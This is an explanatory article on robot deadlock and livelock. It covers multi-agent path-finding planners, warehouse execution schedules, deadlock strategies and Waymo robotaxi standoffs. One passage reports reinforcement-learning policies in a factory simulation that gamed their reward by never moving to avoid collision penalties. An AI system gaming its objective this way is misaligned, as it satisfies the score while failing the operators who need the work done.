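Inheritance matters when a medium-priority robot is nearby. Suppose a high-priority robot needs the cell where a low-priority robot stands, and the low-priority robot's only way out is an empty cell that a medium-priority robot also needs. If the robots chose their moves strictly in order of priority, the medium-priority robot would reserve the empty cell and trap the low-priority one. With inheritance, the low-priority robot moves before the medium-priority one and escapes. Okumura and colleagues took the idea from real-time operating systems, where a low-priority program holding a resource can delay a high-priority program in the same way.

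Pushes can pass along a whole row of robots. The planner still handles each robot only once per step, so planning time grows almost in proportion to the number of robots and is easy to predict.

PIBT guarantees that every robot reaches its goal at least once if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop of at least three cells that visits no cell twice. The proof follows the robot with the highest priority. When it requests the next cell on its shortest path, the pushes at worst go all the way around the loop, and the last robot pushed can take the cell that the first one is leaving. The highest-priority robot therefore always advances and reaches its goal within d steps, where d is the graph's diameter, the longest of all the shortest paths between two cells. Its priority then drops and another robot has the highest priority, so all n robots have reached their goals at least once within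 d × n steps. On an open 20-by-20 grid with 100 robots, this limit is 38 × 100 = 3,800 steps, though real runs should rarely come close to it.

Open grids meet the condition, and so does a ring of one-way aisles, where PIBT would rotate the robots around the ring. If the robots can't rotate this way, the guarantee needs at least one empty cell and a graph that stays connected when any single cell is removed. Any dead end breaks the condition, and almost none of the benchmark maps Okumura and colleagues tested met it. The guarantee also assumes that a robot can leave its cell in one step. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a robot that has to turn first may still be in its cell when the robot pushing it is due to arrive.

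### Where PIBT still gets stuck

The corridor with the side bay has no loops, and PIBT deadlocks there. Suppose robot 1 has the higher priority. It moves to B and requests C, which pushes robot 2. Robot 2's only exit is B, where robot 1 is standing, so the push fails and neither robot moves. Robot 1 keeps the higher priority because it hasn't reached its goal, and the same push fails at every later step. The planner never tries the bay because D is farther from robot 1's goal than B is.

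PIBT can also produce a livelock. In one example, a corridor has cells numbered 1 to 5, with a dead end at 1 and a fork into two side branches at 5. Robot P starts in cell 2 and robot Q in cell 3, and each robot's goal is the other's starting cell. P has the higher priority at first.

| Step | P (goal 3) | Q (goal 2) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | P pushes Q and reaches its goal |
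| 2 | 2 | 3 | Q now has priority and pushes P back |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Q pushes P again and reaches its goal |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | P now has priority and pushes Q back |

After four steps, the robots are back in their starting cells with their original order of priority, so the cycle repeats forever. Each robot keeps reaching its goal, but they are never both at their goals at the same time. PIBT does not guarantee that they will be, even on graphs that meet its condition. In a warehouse, this cycle would end at step 1, because P would receive a new goal on arrival. New goals wouldn't help in the corridor with the bay, because neither robot ever reaches its goal there.

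LaCAM (lazy constraints addition search) escapes both traps by recording where the robots have been. It searches through configurations, each of which gives the position of every robot at one moment. *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Okumura, 2023) explains that LaCAM uses PIBT to generate just one next configuration, which avoids considering 10⁷⁰ joint moves. If the search returns to a configuration it has already visited, as it would at step 2 of the livelock, LaCAM adds a constraint such as "Q must go to cell 4" and uses PIBT to generate another next configuration. The number of configurations is finite, and LaCAM eventually tries every move from each of them, so it finds a solution if one exists.

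LaCAM can take a long time to find a solution when many robots are in narrow corridors, because it may have to try a great many constraints. Okumura therefore added a swap technique to PIBT. When one robot needs to enter a cell that another occupies, the planner runs two quick simulations of the pair, ignoring all other robots. In the first, the robot that needs the cell keeps pushing the other along the corridor, to see whether they will have to change places. The second runs in the opposite direction, to see whether they can reach a cell with at least three neighbours, where there is enough room to change places. If the swap is both necessary and possible, the planner reverses the first robot's list of preferred cells, so that it backs away from its goal and pulls the other robot behind it.

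In the livelock example, Q backs away towards the fork and P follows. Each robot steps into a different branch, and they return in the opposite order. In the corridor with the bay, robot 1 backs out of B, pulling robot 2 in behind it. Robot 1 can move to A or D, which are equally far from its goal. If the tie-break picks D, both robots then have a clear path.

Okumura tested LaCAM with and without the swap technique on a simulated warehouse. The table gives medians for the problems that both versions solved.

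| Robots | Search steps without swap | Search steps with swap | Time without swap | Time with swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 374 | 366 | 0.07 s | 0.11 s |
| 300 | 54,802 | 392 | 3.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 500 | 181,459 | 410 | 18.1 s | 0.5 s |

The extra simulations took more time than they saved with 100 robots, but they made planning 36 times as fast with 500. The improved planner solved 99 per cent of 13,900 benchmark problems, with up to 1,000 robots, within ten seconds each. All its failures were on one map, a maze with passages one cell wide. It also solved every test on a 32-by-32 map where robots filled 90 per cent of the free cells, in a median of 0.63 seconds. These are times to a first solution, which may be far from the best one.

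### Livelock among robots that steer

A car can't move sideways or turn on the spot, so it may be unable to follow a path made of grid moves. *db-LaCAM*, published in December 2025, replaces grid moves with a library of short motions that each robot can physically perform. Livelock is harder to detect with these motions than on a grid, where a planner can check whether a robot has returned to an earlier cell. A steered robot may return to the same spot facing another way, which counts as a new state.

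The planner therefore relies on the sign of livelock described earlier, an estimated distance to the goal that alternately rises and falls. Livelock typically happens when two robots meet head-on and the planner prefers forward motions for both, because these bring them closer to their goals. Sideways motions score worse, so the planner normally never chooses them. Once the planner detects a livelock, it groups the available motions by where they end instead of by how close they bring the robot to the goal. The shortlist then includes motions to either side, and one of these usually lets the robots pass.

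In tests with 10 to 50 simulated robots, db-LaCAM solved every problem, while two earlier planners often failed with 40 or more. It solved one problem with 50 robots in 20 seconds. It is much slower than a grid planner because it has to estimate distances for robots that steer. With four cars towing trailers, the estimates took 6.40 of the 6.47 seconds of planning. It also isn't designed to run while the robots are moving, which a warehouse would need.

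### Planning a short way ahead

In lifelong MAPF, as in a warehouse, a robot that reaches its goal receives another. The main measure of success is throughput, the average number of tasks completed per step. The planner also has to work out the next move before the robots have finished the current one. Many planners therefore resolve conflicts only within a window of the next few steps, let the robots carry out part of the plan, and then plan again.

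Planning only a limited window of steps ahead can cause a deadlock that a full plan would avoid. Suppose a robot enters each end of a corridor one cell wide and 30 cells long. The planner looks ten steps ahead and chooses the plan that leaves the smallest total distance to the goals. At first, the two ten-step paths don't meet, so both robots drive in. Once the paths start to meet, the best-scoring plan has both robots continue and stop just short of each other, because the planner doesn't consider what happens after the tenth step.

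The robots end up face to face in the middle with about 15 cells behind each. If one backs up for ten steps, it moves ten cells away from its goal and lets the other move ten cells closer. Their total distance to the goals is unchanged, so this plan scores no better than both standing still. If a third robot has followed one of them in, backing up on that side scores worse, because two robots retreat for one that advances.

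A slightly longer window would not prevent this. Together, the two robots can cover about 30 cells before they meet. If one waits outside, the other covers one cell per step, so waiting scores better only if the window is longer than about 30 steps, the full length of the corridor. Arita and Okumura (2026), in *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF*, suspect a problem of this kind in their own planner, which performed worse than Guided-PIBT on a large warehouse map with long single-width corridors. Guided-PIBT plans detours using the whole map.

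PIBT uses the shortest possible window, one step. Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2019) extended it to longer windows in *winPIBT* and found that this reduced livelock. Very long windows help less in a working warehouse, because nobody knows where a robot will go after its current goal. In Arita and Okumura's tests, throughput levelled off as the window grew, and planning 20 steps ahead added computing time for little gain. When they gave their planner extra time to improve each ten-step plan, throughput fell. They attribute this to a mismatch between what makes a good short plan and what keeps robots moving across the warehouse floor, which is also the problem in the corridor.

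### What happens as the floor fills

Adding robots increases throughput only up to a point. If n robots each take an average of T steps per task, throughput is n/T. With 100 robots and 40 steps per task, that is 2.5 tasks per step. Doubling the fleet would double this if T stayed the same, but T rises as robots wait and make detours. Once T rises proportionally faster than n, extra robots reduce throughput. Yu and Rus note that on a full floor the only possible moves are rotations. Robots that can't make them would complete no tasks. The best fleet size therefore leaves part of the floor empty, and a better planner can raise that size.

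The busiest cell also limits throughput, since at most one robot can enter it per step. If a tenth of all trips pass through one cell, the floor can complete at most ten trips per step, however many robots it has. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) uses a bound of this type to improve the warehouse layout. It estimates how many shortest paths cross each cell and rearranges the layout to lower the highest count.

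Arita and Okumura's results show that the choice of planner matters on a crowded floor. They compared their planner, LLLG, with RHCR, a well-known windowed method that seeks near-optimal plans by resolving conflicts one at a time. On a 64-by-64 map with obstacles in 20 per cent of its cells, the two had similar throughput with 400 robots, which filled about an eighth of the free cells. With 1,000 robots, which filled almost a third, LLLG did substantially better than every earlier method tested.

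The RHCR planner often failed with 1,000 robots on an obstacle-free 48-by-48 floor, where they filled 43 per cent of the cells. It ran out of time to find a conflict-free plan and fell back on a simpler method that made many robots wait. The waiting robots added to the congestion, which made the next plan harder to find. Arita and Okumura stopped a run when more than half the robots were standing still. The robots had plenty of open floor around them, so the planner's time limit caused the failures, not the layout.

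PIBT and LaCAM always produced a move in time, but they sent too many robots through the middle of the map, where shortest paths tend to cross. LLLG reduces this crowding by first planning a tentative path for each robot's next several steps, avoiding the other robots' tentative paths where possible. PIBT then favors moves that follow these paths.

By late 2026, several planners could handle 10,000 simulated robots. *Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF* (Sanjay and Li, 2026) describes one called PUSH, which saves time by replanning paths for only some of the robots at each step. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) describes driving policies trained on small maps with 8 to 64 robots and reused on 256-by-256 maps with 2,000 to 20,000 robots.

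| Planner | Largest fleet reported | Planning time per step | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLLG | 10,000 | Under 1 s with 10,000 robots | About 30% above PIBT |
| PUSH | 10,000 | Under 1 s with thousands of robots | Significantly above every planner compared |
| Learned policies | 20,000 | Under 10 ms with 10,000 robots | Similar to or above the best rival on each of six layouts |

The table's rows come from different maps and computers, so they don't show which planner is best. RHCR could not keep up with 2,000 robots in the warehouse where LLLG handled 10,000. The learned policies ran 34 to 320 times as fast as the rival with the highest throughput on each layout, but speed and high average throughput do not guarantee, as PIBT does, that every robot will eventually arrive. All the figures are for simulated robots that complete every move on time, whereas real robots run late and break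 down.

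## How warehouse robots jam while carrying out a good plan

Planning software usually assumes that robots carry out every move perfectly and on time. According to *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025), it typically even assumes that they can change speed instantly. Real robots need time to speed up, and they stop when a person walks past or something falls off a shelf. A single delay can turn a collision-free plan into a deadlock, even among robots other than the delayed one.

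### One late robot and two crossings

Suppose two crossings, X and Y, lie side by side, with X to the west. Each has room for one robot.

- Robot 1 comes from the north, passes through X and leaves to the south.
- Robot 2 comes from the west, passes through X and then Y, and leaves to the east.
- Robot 3 comes from the north into Y, turns west into X and leaves to the south.

The table compares the plan with what happens if a pedestrian delays robot 1 in X for two steps while robot 3 moves at its planned times.

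| Step | Plan | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 1 in X | Robot 1 in X |
| 2 | Robot 2 in X | Robot 1 still in X, robot 2 waits outside |
| 3 | Robot 2 in Y | Robot 1 still in X, robot 2 waits outside |
| 4 | Robot 3 in Y | Robot 1 leaves, robot 2 enters X, robot 3 enters Y |
| 5 | Robot 3 in X | Robot 2 needs Y, robot 3 needs X, neither can move |

Robot 2's sensors kept it from hitting robot 1. *Towards Holistic Approach to Robust Execution of MAPF Plans* (2025) warns of such collisions when robots follow a plan blindly after a delay. Robot 3 was on time and entered an empty crossing, but its sensors could not detect that robot 2 still had to pass through Y.

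One remedy is to make all the robots finish each step before any starts the next. This preserves the plan, but every robot then moves at the pace of the slowest, and *Should I Replan?* (2026) notes that the whole job takes longer.

### Keeping the order instead of the times

A plan also sets the order in which robots pass through each place, and robots can keep to that order however late they are. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues built a control system on this idea in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (2019). Three of the five authors worked at Amazon Robotics.

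Their system converts the plan into an action dependency graph, which has one dot for each robot's every action. Arrows link each robot's actions in sequence. When two robots use the same cell, another arrow runs from the first robot's move out of the cell to the second robot's move in. A robot may start an action only after other robots have finished all of their actions that have arrows leading to it.

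In the example, one arrow runs from robot 2 leaving Y to robot 3 entering Y. So when robot 1 is late, robot 3 waits north of Y, robot 2 passes through both crossings, and robot 3 follows. All three robots arrive later than planned, but none get stuck.

If the graph has no closed loop of arrows, the robots cannot deadlock. From any unfinished action, we can follow the arrows back through the unfinished actions that must come before it. Without a loop, this search never returns to the same action, so it must end at one whose predecessors are all finished. The robot assigned that action can move now. Once it has finished, the same reasoning applies to the remaining actions until none are left. This proof relies on the assumption, stated by Hönig and colleagues, that every robot eventually finishes what it has started.

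Some collision-free plans produce a loop, such as the rotation described in the previous section, in which robots filling a ring all move at once. Hönig and colleagues' robots cannot synchronise their moves precisely enough to carry it out, but the problem can be detected from the loop before any robot moves. A planner can also avoid these loops altogether. *CREST* (2026), a system for rearranging warehouse shelves, uses plans that stay collision-free if a robot is one step late. In such a plan, every arrow leads from an earlier step to a later one, so the arrows cannot form a loop.

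The system needs little communication because robots report finished actions instead of constantly broadcasting their positions. It also lets a robot with three forward moves in its queue drive them without stopping after each cell. Many warehouses use an older method in which the software plans each robot's route separately and reserves cells in a shared table. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that dependency graphs offer the same guarantees against delays.

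### When one robot stops for a long time

When the order is fixed, one robot's breakdown can hold up others. If robot 1 breaks down on its way to X, robots 2 and 3 must wait outside two empty crossings until someone repairs it. The stoppage can spread to every robot whose next action depends on robot 2 or 3, but it isn't a deadlock, because robot 1 isn't waiting for either of them.

*A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) addresses this by letting the controller reverse some arrows while the robots are moving. Here the controller could send robots 2 and 3 through X ahead of robot 1. But it has to choose the reversals together. If it put robot 3 ahead of robot 1 and left the other arrows alone, the robots would deadlock, with robot 1 waiting for robot 3, robot 3 for robot 2, and robot 2 for robot 1.

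Reordering doesn't help if robot 1 breaks down inside X, because the others need new routes. In Hönig and colleagues' system, a robot that meets an unexpected obstacle stops, clears its queue and waits for a new plan. Replanning after every short delay would be wasteful, so *Should I Replan?* investigates how software can learn when replanning is worthwhile. As delays occur, the software updates the expected start and finish times of every later action, which shows how far each delay will spread.

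### Prevention, avoidance and recovery

Engineers still use three older strategies to deal with deadlock among guided vehicles: prevention, avoidance, and detection with recovery. One-way aisles are a form of prevention, but they make trips longer. Zone control, another form of prevention, divides the floor into areas and admits one vehicle to each at a time.

A single zone around X and Y would have prevented the deadlock in the example, but it would also have kept robot 3 out of Y while robot 1 was only using X. Separate zones would not have helped, because robots 2 and 3 would each have held one zone while waiting for the other zone. A zone therefore must cover the whole conflict. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) says that designers often have to allocate zones for the worst case, which wastes space on crowded floors, and that scheduling dozens of tasks with such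 methods can take tens of seconds.

With avoidance, the control system leaves the aisles open in both directions but checks each move before allowing it. The classic check is the banker's algorithm, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra designed for operating systems. It works like a bank that grants a loan only if all its customers could still borrow up to their limits and repay in some order. Each program declares the most it might need, and the system handles a request in four steps.

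1. It supposes that it has granted the request.
2. It looks for a program whose remaining needs it could meet from what is free.
3. It supposes that this program finishes and returns everything it holds.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every program has finished or no remaining program can.

If every program can finish, the state is safe and the system grants the request. Otherwise the requesting program waits. A controller could treat each robot's remaining route as its declared need. It would then keep robot 3 out of Y at step 4, because if robot 3 entered, robots 2 and 3 would each need the crossing that the other held.

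The same check would also forbid harmless moves. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a one-way ring of four cells, and each is heading for the other's position. Both can drive halfway round, because each frees its cell as it moves. But the algorithm classifies the state as unsafe, because each robot needs a cell that the other holds and the algorithm assumes that a program keeps everything until it finishes. Müller concludes that the algorithm cannot be applied directly to robot paths, where robots take up space as they go and conflicts depend on local movements. An exact check would allow the harmless moves, but Oriolo and Russo Russo's result means that it can take far too long when each place has room for only one vehicle.

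Detecting deadlocks and recovering from them makes vehicles drive further. In Müller's simulations of an eight-hour shift, vehicles recovered from hundreds of deadlocks with an average detour of about 20 metres each, so 300 deadlocks would add about six kilometres of driving. Müller also describes a fourth option, the ostrich algorithm, which is to ignore deadlocks and have maintenance staff restart stuck vehicles. This can be sensible if deadlocks are rare and the software to handle them would cost more than the stoppages.

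Müller reports two series of simulations comparing the three main strategies. The first covered six warehouse layouts with three to nine vehicles and aisles 15 to 45 metres long, and no strategy was best in every case. In one layout, throughput under prevention fell sharply once there were more than about five to seven vehicles. In another, waits were shorter under recovery than under avoidance in the longer aisles, but longer in 15-metre aisles with up to six vehicles.

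The second series added breakdowns, with vehicles available 91 to 99 per cent of the time and repairs averaging 5 to 120 minutes. Avoidance gave the best throughput, and recovery kept up only when disruptions were mild. With the fewest breakdowns and the quickest repairs, seven vehicles using avoidance handled up to 120 units an hour, while ten using prevention handled fewer.

### Robots that learn to get past one another

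Müller's main experiments, published in November 2025, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach robots to handle deadlocks. Each robot moved on a simulated grid and could see a five-by-five square of cells around itself. It earned half a point the first time it reached its goal and another point when every robot was at its goal, and it lost a point for each collision. The robots shared one trained network, but each acted on its own view.

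Müller trained policies with two standard algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, and compared them with two planners. MA-A* searches the joint moves of all the robots. CBS (conflict-based search) plans each path separately. When paths conflict, it forbids a robot from using the contested cell at that step and plans its path again. The table shows how many of 100 random four-robot problems each method solved in each layout, with a time limit of one minute per problem.

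| Layout | MA-A* | CBS | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with regular blocks of shelves | 100 | 83 | 96 | 90 |
| The same with dead-end aisles | 23 | 33 | 100 | 88 |
| Warehouse with diagonal aisles | 44 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| Factory floor | 34 | 77 | 97 | 93 |

The learned policies had the clearest advantage in the aisles with dead ends, where robots have little room to get out of one another's way. They had no such advantage in the ordinary warehouse, where MA-A* solved every problem. CBS solutions also took fewer steps there, with a median of 18 against 22.5 for PPO.

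The experiment shows that trained robots can outperform two slow planners in tight layouts, but not that learning beats planning in general. The planners probably failed because they ran out of time, since CBS finds a solution to any problem that has one if it runs long enough, and a complete joint search should too. Faster planners such as LaCAM can handle hundreds of robots within seconds. The experiment also did not compare the trained policies with one-way aisles or the other older strategies.

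Learned policies did worse in conditions unlike their training. Those trained with four robots coped with up to about eight in the ordinary warehouse, then declined as more were added. PPO failed completely with more than 17 robots, and CBS with more than 13. A PPO policy trained only on the factory floor solved an average of 34.3 per cent of problems across all four layouts. Adding the warehouse with diagonal aisles to the training raised this to 57.9 per cent, with no more training in total. Adding small, deadlock-prone scenarios instead lowered it to 9.7 per cent, so practice on those scenarios did not carry over to the four layouts. Müller trained each of these policies only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

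The learned policies struggled most in Plant Simulation, a program that companies use to model factories. One to four vehicles carried products along two-way tracks with room for only one vehicle. Policies lost one point per collision and a hundredth of a point per second for each idle workstation. The training was meant to keep vehicles moving, but many policies learned to avoid collisions by never moving. Standing still was attractive because it scored −20 when two workstations were idle for 1,000 seconds, while the best policy that Müller found for two vehicles averaged only −16.9.

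### Evidence from working warehouses

Some problems that occur on a real warehouse floor don't appear in simulation. Cao tested a control system called SCALE in a warehouse for three days, and also reports simulations and other industrial deployments with guided vehicles and forklifts. The system releases only a few steps of each robot's path at a time. Before releasing more, it checks the planned steps for circular dependencies and replans the paths of the robots involved as a group. It also moves idle robots out of the way. To decide whether two moves conflict, it uses the whole area a vehicle sweeps while turning, because a long forklift can block a cell that its path on the map never enters.

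Cao claims that, over three days in one warehouse, the system ran without collisions or deadlocks and raised throughput by more than 30 per cent. That is too little evidence to establish how often an unusual combination of delays would cause a jam.

*DeepFleet* (2025) describes models that Amazon Robotics trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses worldwide. The company compared four designs. One uses each robot's neighbourhood, another relates robots to places on the floor, a third treats the fleet as an image, and the fourth represents the floor as a graph. Amazon reports that two of them make effective use of more data as the models grow.

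The paper evaluates these designs by how well they predict what the fleet will do. Good predictions could help a planner keep robots away from future congestion, but neither prediction accuracy nor throughput measures how often robots deadlock. Comparing operators would require the number of deadlocks per robot-hour and the time it took to clear them.

### Robots from several suppliers

A warehouse may buy carts from one company and forklifts from another. The German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA developed a common interface, VDA 5050, so that one fleet control system can direct them all. A press release, VDA (2026), describes version 3.0 as the first to account for key features of robots that navigate freely.

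VDA's specification *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines how fleet control sends orders and robots report progress and faults. It lists detecting and resolving deadlocks among the minimum functions of fleet control, but explicitly leaves out the methods. Two products can therefore both follow the standard but handle the same deadlock differently, and one may handle it badly.

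Version 3.0 does let fleet control define one-way zones and zones that a robot may enter only with permission. Fleet control can also require robots to submit their planned paths for approval in certain areas. If permission zones overlap, a robot must have permission for all of them before it enters the shared area. But this rule doesn't cover separate zones that a robot passes through one after the other. If X and Y were separate zones, fleet control could admit robot 2 to X and robot 3 to Y without breaking the standard, and the two robots would deadlock as before.

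Fleet control can also withdraw permission from a robot that is already inside a zone. The robot then reacts as the zone's settings prescribe, but it still takes up space, so the standard requires fleet control to treat the permission as valid until the robot has acknowledged the withdrawal. A robot that loses its connection continues only to the last point that fleet control has released, where it may block other robots.

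Fleet control does not direct everything that moves on the floor. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues, 2023) describes sites where mobile robots work among people, manually driven vehicles and older guided vehicles. Fleet control cannot make a forklift driver wait for a robot, so a dependency graph cannot guarantee that the driver will keep to the planned order.

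The same difficulty arises if each supplier keeps its own fleet control, because VDA 5050 covers communication between a fleet control and its robots, not between two fleet controls. Suppose robots 2 and 3 belong to different suppliers. Each supplier's dependency graph contains only its own robot and has no loop, yet the two robots can still deadlock at X and Y. Each fleet control would detect only that an obstacle was blocking its robot. The warehouse operator would have to prevent the deadlock with a local rule, such as admitting only one supplier's robots to the two crossings at a time.

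## Robotaxis of one company blocking one another

Unlike a warehouse planner, a robotaxi company cannot plan every movement on a public street, because it does not control most of the traffic there. The company assigns trips centrally, but each car drives itself. When two of its cars meet in a narrow street, each has to predict what the other will do, much as it would with a delivery van.

The best-documented cases involve Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 450,000 in December. Such growth makes meetings between its cars much more common, because doubling the number of cars in a district roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet.

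### What Waymo's cars share

Waymo (2020) explained that its cars can detect a change in the road by comparing their sensor data with their maps. The car then reroutes itself and sends the change to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. Waymo (2023) later wrote that its driving software learns from road events across the entire fleet.

The cars therefore share facts about the road, and software updates pass on lessons from past drives. Neither statement mentions sharing intentions, such as a plan to reverse into a driveway. Suppose a parked van leaves room for only one car at a time, and two Waymos approach from opposite directions. Both may have the van on their maps, but the maps don't show which car should go first.

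Pena (2024), in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, reported that Waymo "would love" to have a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles as the technology advances, which suggests that its cars did not recognise one another in August 2024. Waymo may have added such a feature since then. It would be a useful first step towards a tie-break, such as comparing serial numbers.

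### The freezing robot problem

A car that does not receive other cars' intentions has to predict them, and some prediction methods make it stop. Trautman and Krause studied this "freezing robot" problem in pedestrian crowds in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). The robot predicts where each person will walk, then looks for a path that avoids everyone. In complex enough surroundings, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

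Trautman and Krause found that individual predictions and their uncertainty have little to do with why robots freeze in crowds. Uncertainty does grow the further ahead a robot predicts, and the areas where each person might be soon cover every way through. Better prediction would shrink these areas, but as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains, a robot that knew everyone's exact path could still freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation between robot and people.

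For example, three people, each 50 centimetres wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. They are evenly spaced, which leaves four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. If the planner treats the three paths as fixed, it finds no gap wide enough for the robot, however accurately it has predicted the paths. In practice, two neighbours would each step 15 centimetres aside and open a gap of 67.5 centimetres. The planner misses this option because it assumes that people won't respond to the robot.

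The remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Trautman and his co-workers developed a method for this called interacting Gaussian processes. It assigns a probability to each set of paths, with one path for each person and one for the robot, and that probability is low if any two paths come too close. The robot then follows its own path from a probable set, in which people make room for it.

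*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that a version of this method did about as well as human remote operators in crowds of about one person per square metre. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner, of a type common in robotic tour guides, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

All this depends on the others making room. The method in *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from zones where it is likely to freeze, which reduces freezing but cannot eliminate it without human cooperation. When two robotaxis meet, both stop if neither car's planner predicts that the other will make room, and both advance until they have to brake if both planners predict it. Two cars with the same software therefore need something to break the symmetry between them, as well as a model that predicts cooperation.

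Waymo's cars have been too cautious in ordinary traffic. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another car used to let the other car go first. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. The company had therefore been making them "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in San Francisco.

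Assertiveness works well with human drivers, who usually wait once they see another car start to move. It should help less when two Waymos meet, because the same update makes both more assertive. Waymo has not published enough about its planner to show how it models other cars, so freezing is a possible but unconfirmed explanation for a stationary Waymo.

### Honking in a San Francisco depot, August 2024

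In the summer of 2024, Waymo began parking cars between rides in a lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco. The cars honked at one another, and residents of the apartment buildings next door were soon losing sleep. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the first honking to 28 July. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* reports that the noise peaked at around 4 a.m. and describes a resident's video of more than two dozen cars in the lot. Another resident, the software engineer Sophia Tung, pointed two cameras at the lot and broadcast it around the clock from 5 August. The public evidence is therefore much better than for most robotaxi incidents.

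Waymo told CBS News that it had recently introduced a feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which made a car honk if another vehicle reversed too close to it. The company had not expected this to happen so often in its own parking lots. Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined Tung's livestream on 19 August to apologise. Pena reports that he explained the feature was meant to reduce collisions even where the Waymo would not be at fault.

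Waymo's honking feature evidently made no exception for other Waymos. A horn can alert a distracted human driver, but a reversing Waymo has sensors on all sides and does not need the warning.

Waymo needed more than one attempt to stop the honking. It announced a software update on a Tuesday, but the cars honked again that night, according to Newser. Tung told The Verge (*Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, 2024) that on the first night after the patch, several cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building. Her cameras recorded more honking at 4 a.m. the following Saturday, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. By the time Nihalani spoke, Waymo had made a second change, and Tung had heard no honking on the Sunday night.

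This was a livelock only if the honking cars failed to park, as one report suggests. World Culture Pictorial's *Endless Honking of Waymo’s Driverless Taxis Wakes a Neighborhood*, a reposted news story, describes cars programmed to honk when they near other vehicles and then change direction. It also quotes a resident who heard a honk about every four seconds. At that rate, 25 cars would average nine honks each in 15 minutes, which seems high if each car reversed into a space only once.

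The number of honks may have a more ordinary explanation. Digital Trends reported that when a Waymo reversed into a space, the parked cars nearby would start honking. One manoeuvre could then set off several horns, and more as the lot filled up. Tung noticed that the honking got worse when cars bunched up or when the line of waiting cars reached the street, which fits either explanation.

The honking was more likely a side effect. A parked car that honks is not trying to go anywhere, and none of the reports describes a car that repeatedly tried to park and failed. On the three-question test, the cars reacted to one another, but there is no evidence of a closed chain. The cars that missed the lot after the patch more likely had a routing fault, although Waymo's public explanations dealt with the horns. A resident also posted video of six cars that drove into an adjoining street and appeared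 to get stuck at the end, which may have been a real jam.

### Two standoffs in San Francisco streets

On 6 December 2025, a TikTok user filmed three Waymos blocking a steep dead-end street in San Francisco. One was facing uphill and had touched another, which seemed to be coming out of a driveway. A third was heading downhill and could not get past them. A resident who had just driven out of his garage was stuck behind the third car. Zhou notes that the video, which drew millions of views, shows only the aftermath.

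Waymo told Zhou that two unoccupied cars had made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street, and that its roadside staff then drove them back to the depot manually. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the company said it was looking into the incident further. The video and these statements are the whole public record, and neither establishes which car was moving when the cars touched.

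Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when several meet in a tight space. Human drivers use eye contact and body language in these situations, he said, and too much caution can lead to indecision or minor bumps. This plausibly explains how two cautious cars might get stuck, but it fits this incident less well because the cars had already collided by the time anyone filmed them standing still.

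The standoff in the video was probably not a deadlock. A driverless car that has hit something would normally stay put until somebody has checked it, so the two cars were most likely waiting for Waymo's staff and not for each other. The third car was waiting for those two, and KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that it appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. The chain of waiting ended with the people who came to drive the cars away and did not loop back to any of the cars.

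Miscoordination may have occurred a few seconds earlier. A multi-point turn takes up the full width of a street, and a second car approaching during the turn occupies room the first one needs. If both cars were moving, each may have chosen a movement that was safe only if the other stayed still, and either could have prevented the contact by waiting. If one car was stationary and the other reversed into it, the moving car alone made an error, as it would have by hitting any parked vehicle.

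An earlier video looks more like a true deadlock. On 15 November 2024, an Instagram user posted footage of four Waymos around an Amazon van on a San Francisco street. According to Zhou, two were stuck behind the van, a third had stopped while apparently trying to pass it from the opposite direction, and the fourth was stuck behind the third.

If the first car behind the van had already pulled out to overtake, it was facing the first oncoming Waymo in the only free lane, and each needed the other's space. Neither could back up because each had another Waymo behind it. This would have closed the chain, with the cars all waiting for one another. They could have avoided it if the overtaking car had stayed behind the van until both oncoming cars had passed. The case would then count as miscoordination on all three questions.

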